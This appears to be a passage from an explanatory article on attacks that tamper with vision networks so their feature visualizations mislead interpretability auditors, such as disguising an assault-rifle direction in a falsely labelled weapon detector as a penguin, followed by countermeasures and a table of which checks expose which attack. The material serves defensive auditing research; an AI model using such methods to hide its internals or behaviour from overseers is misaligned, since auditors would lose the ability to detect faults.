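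They wanted to disguise a direction in one of the encoder's late layers. To find it, they averaged the layer's activations for 27 hand-picked photographs of assault rifles and subtracted the average for 500 random ImageNet photographs. If a layer had only two neurons and these averages were $(4, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, the direction would be $(3, 0)$, and a photograph's score would be three times the activation of the first neuron. They then used Gradient Slingshots on the encoder to make the visualization of the rifle direction show a gentoo penguin.

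| Measure | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Assault rifles classified as "not a weapon" | 100% | 100% |
| Other weapons classified as weapons | 99.30% | 98.04% |
| AUROC of the direction for assault rifles | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUROC of the direction for gentoo penguins | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| CLIP similarity between visualization and target | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The direction still separates assault rifles from other images almost perfectly, although its visualization is now a recognizable penguin. A random penguin photograph scores higher on this direction than a random other photograph 62% of the time, up from half the time before the attack. This separation is far too weak to make the direction a penguin detector.

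The attack made the detector somewhat worse, nearly tripling the share of other weapons it missed, from 0.70% to 1.96%. One likely reason is that the preservation loss in this experiment covered only the rifle direction, so the training did not directly protect the layer's other activations. An auditor who saw only the manipulated detector would have no earlier figure for comparison, and a 98% detection rate would hardly look suspicious.

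### How the auditor would go wrong

In the scenario Bareeva and colleagues describe, the auditor splits the encoder's activations into many directions, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, and interprets each direction from its visualization alone. The auditor then uses an attribution method to find which directions contributed to the detector's answers. In the original detector, the visualization of one direction would show a rifle, and that direction would count strongly toward "not a weapon", which would expose the false labels. After the attack, the visualization of the same direction shows a penguin. Since a penguin isn't a weapon, the auditor has no reason to look further. Bareeva and colleagues say the attack makes discovering the false labels "effectively impossible".

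That conclusion assumes that the auditor looks only at visualizations. It is also partly a thought experiment, because no auditors took part and the reported results cover only the disguise, not the decomposition or the attribution. Either of those two steps could reveal the attack. A sparse autoencoder might find a direction slightly different from the one the attackers computed. The fine-tuning shaped the slope only for the attackers' direction, so the auditor's direction might produce a different picture.

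Attribution methods such as Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which Bareeva and colleagues suggest, explain the network's answer to a particular image. The rifle direction contributes most when the image contains a rifle. An auditor who knew the image showed a rifle would see that the detector's answer was wrong without a visualization. The disguise works best if the auditor runs attribution over a large collection of images and looks only at the totals.

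Testing the model on a few photographs of assault rifles would also expose this fault. The scenario is more convincing when an auditor would not think to test for the fault or lacks suitable images to do so.

Bareeva and colleagues created the fault and hid it themselves, and in the other attacks, too, researchers altered the networks for the demonstration. Geirhos and colleagues say they don't know whether attempts to deceive an auditor this way could become realistic. They acknowledge that someone could misuse their methods, but think the risk is lower if auditors know about the methods.

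### Inspecting the architecture

An auditor can compare the network's layers with the published design. Bareeva and colleagues point out that feature visualization already requires full access to the weights, so this comparison needs no extra access.

An auditor who counted the weights would find the silent units that Geirhos and colleagues added to ResNet-50. A standard ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, and giving a late layer a second set of 512 filters adds about 2.4 million, or 9%. The *Mona Lisa* filter is just as easy to spot, with 150,528 weights, while the largest filters in a standard Inception-V1 cover 7 by 7 pixels.

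Bareeva and colleagues consider such additions easy to detect, but they base this on the designs and did not test it with inspectors. If a developer uses its own architecture, the auditor has no published design to compare it with and has to work out what each part is for. Inspecting the architecture can't reveal fine-tuning attacks, because they change only the values of the weights.

### Comparing the picture with real images

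Bareeva and colleagues propose detecting Gradient Slingshots by looking at the images that activate the unit most. The preservation loss should keep the unit's ranking of photographs roughly the same. Small changes can reorder images with similar activations, but photographs of wolf spiders activate a "wolf spider" unit so much more than most other photographs that they remain near the top. An auditor would see a Dalmatian in the synthetic picture and mostly spiders in the top-ranked photographs.

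Bareeva and colleagues tested in two networks whether the attack changes which images most activate the unit. In both, the top nine images mostly showed the original concept before and after the attack. The overlap between the top 100 images before and after was 0.84 for the rifle direction and 0.56 for the "wolf spider" unit. For the rifle direction, about 91 of the 100 images stayed on the list, and no penguin appeared among the top 100.

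The overlap may be lower for "wolf spider" because the validation set contains only 50 photographs of wolf spiders, so at least half of the unit's top 100 images must show something else. Those other images probably have similar activations, and a small change can push many of them off the list. For the rifle direction, the researchers added 40 photographs of assault rifles to those already in the validation set, so there were more clear examples to fill the list.

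These overlaps show that the original concept survives, but they don't measure how well an auditor would detect the attack. Calculating them requires the original network. An auditor without it has to compare the synthetic picture with the photographs for the same unit and judge whether they match. The experiment gives no rate of missed attacks or false alarms for this judgment. False alarms are a concern because a unit in an ordinary network can respond to several unrelated things, and its visualization may show only one of them.

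Looking at more images can help an auditor. In further examples, Bareeva and colleagues found that the attack sometimes changed the top images substantially, but a broader sample of the strongly activating images often revealed the original concept. An auditor who looked at only five or nine photographs could miss the original concept.

The check also depends on the auditor's dataset. If the dataset has no photographs of assault rifles, the top-activating images for the rifle direction would show something else, perhaps other long metal objects. Bareeva and colleagues note that their method relies on labelled test data and may work less well on images unlike those the network was trained for.

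The fooling circuit and silent units should be at least as easy to expose this way, because they are designed to leave the ranking of photographs almost unchanged. The comparison also works against push-up decoys, where the photographs change but the synthetic picture stays nearly the same.

ProxPulse is harder to catch because it changes both the synthesized visualizations and the dataset images that most activate a unit. Bareeva and colleagues argue that if a unit's top images no longer fit its original concept, the unit has probably lost its function. That loss would matter only to an attacker who needs the unit to keep working. An auditor could still become suspicious because nearly all channels in the attacked layer look alike.

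### Starting elsewhere or changing the method

Gradient Slingshots depends on where visualization runs begin, so an auditor might start from a photograph or a strongly coloured image instead, hoping to reach one of the unit's original maxima.

It is unclear how far from the centre of the slingshot zone a run must start to escape the manipulation. For ResNet-50, Bareeva and colleagues list a radius of 0.01 for the zone. But the starting list has roughly 150,000 entries, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, so a typical start is about 4 from the centre. Unless the listed radius applies to each entry separately, the runs began well outside the zone and still produced parts of a Dalmatian. A slightly unusual start may therefore make no difference.

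Starting the visualization from a photograph did not help against the silent units of Geirhos and colleagues. Turning off the random distortions also did not mislead the classifier in their fooling circuit.

An auditor could also change the visualization method. MACO, a 2023 method popular for transformers, also represents an image as a sum of waves, but it fixes the strength of each wave and adjusts only how the waves line up. Bareeva and colleagues used it on the ViT-L/32 whose "broccoli" unit they had manipulated to show sea lions, without fine-tuning the network again. In 100 runs, the pictures consistently matched the caption about sea lions better than the one about broccoli. They looked like tiled versions of the target because MACO's recommended settings show the network only 20–25% of the image at each step.

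The attack probably carried over because MACO searches a restricted part of the same space of waves. Bareeva and colleagues call the result preliminary, and it comes from one unit in one network, but it shows that switching to a newer method doesn't necessarily reveal the original concept.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest a more specific countermeasure for silent units, which is to raise the activation only to a chosen threshold instead of as far as possible. If the auditor stopped at the highest activation that any photograph produces, the added units would stay off and the visualization would show what the original unit responds to. This would not help against Gradient Slingshots, because the false maximum can be lower than the unit's response to photographs. But ordinary visualizations usually activate a unit much more than photographs do, so an auditor could treat a visualization that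 activates the unit much less than its top photographs as a warning sign.

An auditor could also compare a network's activations for synthetic pictures with its activations for photographs of the same class. Geirhos and colleagues proposed this comparison as a sanity check for visualization methods. It would be hard to use for detecting tampering, because visualizations from an unmodified network already fail it in most layers. A visualization can also pass the check and still mislead. If every cow in the training data stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass, a realistic visualization of a cow on grass would pass but wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows.

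### Pruning to a sparse circuit

Pruning can recover the original visualization without a second copy of the network, as it did for one AlexNet channel manipulated with ProxPulse. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* concludes that an auditor can detect the manipulation by looking at circuits of low or moderate sparsity.

The same idea should work particularly well against silent units. On photographs, the added term is off and passes no gradient, so every added weight gets an attribution score of exactly zero. Pruning therefore removes the added filters first, leaving the original filter and its original visualization.

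It is less clear whether pruning would work against the other attacks on synthetic visualizations. In the fooling circuit, the attacker's unit also scores zero on photographs, because its gate is closed. But the classifier scores zero too if its output is rounded, and removing the classifier could stop the gates from working properly. Gradient Slingshots adds no separate parts that pruning could remove. If the network builds the Dalmatian from features it also uses for photographs, as Bareeva and colleagues suspect, those features may survive pruning.

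Pruning can't expose CircuitBreaker, because the attack changes the kernel ranking that pruning relies on. The attack also leaves the circuit head's visualization largely unchanged, so there is no false image of the head for pruning to remove.

### Comparing the network with a trusted copy

If the auditor has the original network, comparing its weights with those of the audited network will reveal any change. This should work against every attack, since all of them add or alter weights. It could also work for the weapon detector. The developer didn't need to change CLIP's encoder to build it, and OpenAI has published the encoder's weights, so an auditor could download them and find that the detector's encoder was different.

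Developers often have good reasons to fine-tune a public network, so a difference between their copy and the original does not prove deception. To investigate further, the auditor can visualize the same units in both. If a unit's visualization shows a rifle in the public network and a penguin in the developer's copy, but the unit responds to the same photographs in both, fine-tuning for the task is not a convincing explanation for the changed visualization.

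An auditor cannot compare the manipulated network with an unmanipulated version if the developer trained the network from scratch and kept or shared only the manipulated one. The auditor can trust a copy only if the attacker had no chance to alter it, so an earlier version from the same developer offers less assurance than a public one from someone else.

### Which checks work against which attacks

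In the table, "exposed" means the check reveals the manipulation or the original concept, and "missed" means it reveals neither. "Tested" entries come from experiments on the attack, while "inferred" entries follow from how the attack works. A dash means the check concerns a kind of picture the attack is not meant to change.

| Attack | Architecture | Synthetic picture compared with top-activating images | Different start or method | Sparse circuit | Trusted copy |
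|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling circuit | exposed (inferred) | exposed (inferred) | missed without random distortions (classifier tested) | unclear (inferred) | exposed (inferred) |
| Silent units | exposed (inferred) | exposed (inferred) | missed when starting from a photograph (tested) | exposed (inferred) | exposed (inferred) |
| Gradient Slingshots | missed (inferred) | exposed (tested) | missed with MACO (tested), unclear with distant starts (inferred) | unclear (inferred) | exposed (inferred) |
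| Push-down and push-up | missed (inferred) | exposed (tested on a few channels) | — | unclear (inferred) | exposed (inferred) |
| ProxPulse | missed (inferred) | missed (tested) | unclear (inferred) | exposed (tested) | exposed (inferred) |
| CircuitBreaker | missed (inferred) | — | — | missed (tested) | exposed (inferred) |

The tested entries are based on small samples. Bareeva and colleagues report overlaps for two units in the comparison with top-activating images. The pruning result for ProxPulse comes from a few circuits in AlexNet.

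### Attackers who know about the checks

Geirhos and colleagues think it is easy to develop a detector for a known fooling method, but there are a great many possible methods. They expect a contest like the one over adversarial examples, in which attackers revise their methods after each new defence. Researchers in that field now largely agree that a defence must withstand attacks designed specifically against it.

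The test of the top-activating images did not meet this standard. The check works because Bareeva and colleagues' attack is designed to preserve the unit's responses to photographs. The photographs used for the preservation loss included 200 of assault rifles and 200 of gentoo penguins, which probably helped keep penguins out of the rifle direction's top 100. An attacker with different priorities could leave weaker evidence. Geirhos and colleagues say that a version of their silent units could also change the top-activating photographs. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, which introduced attacks on both pictures and circuits, calls for further work on defences and on more robust ways to find circuits.

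Auditors have some advantage if the attacker can't predict what they will do. Gradient Slingshots relies on a predictable starting point, and the push-down attack was less effective on photographs the attacker had not used. An auditor who brings new photographs and varies the starting point is therefore harder to prepare for than one who uses the developer's images and a public library's default settings.
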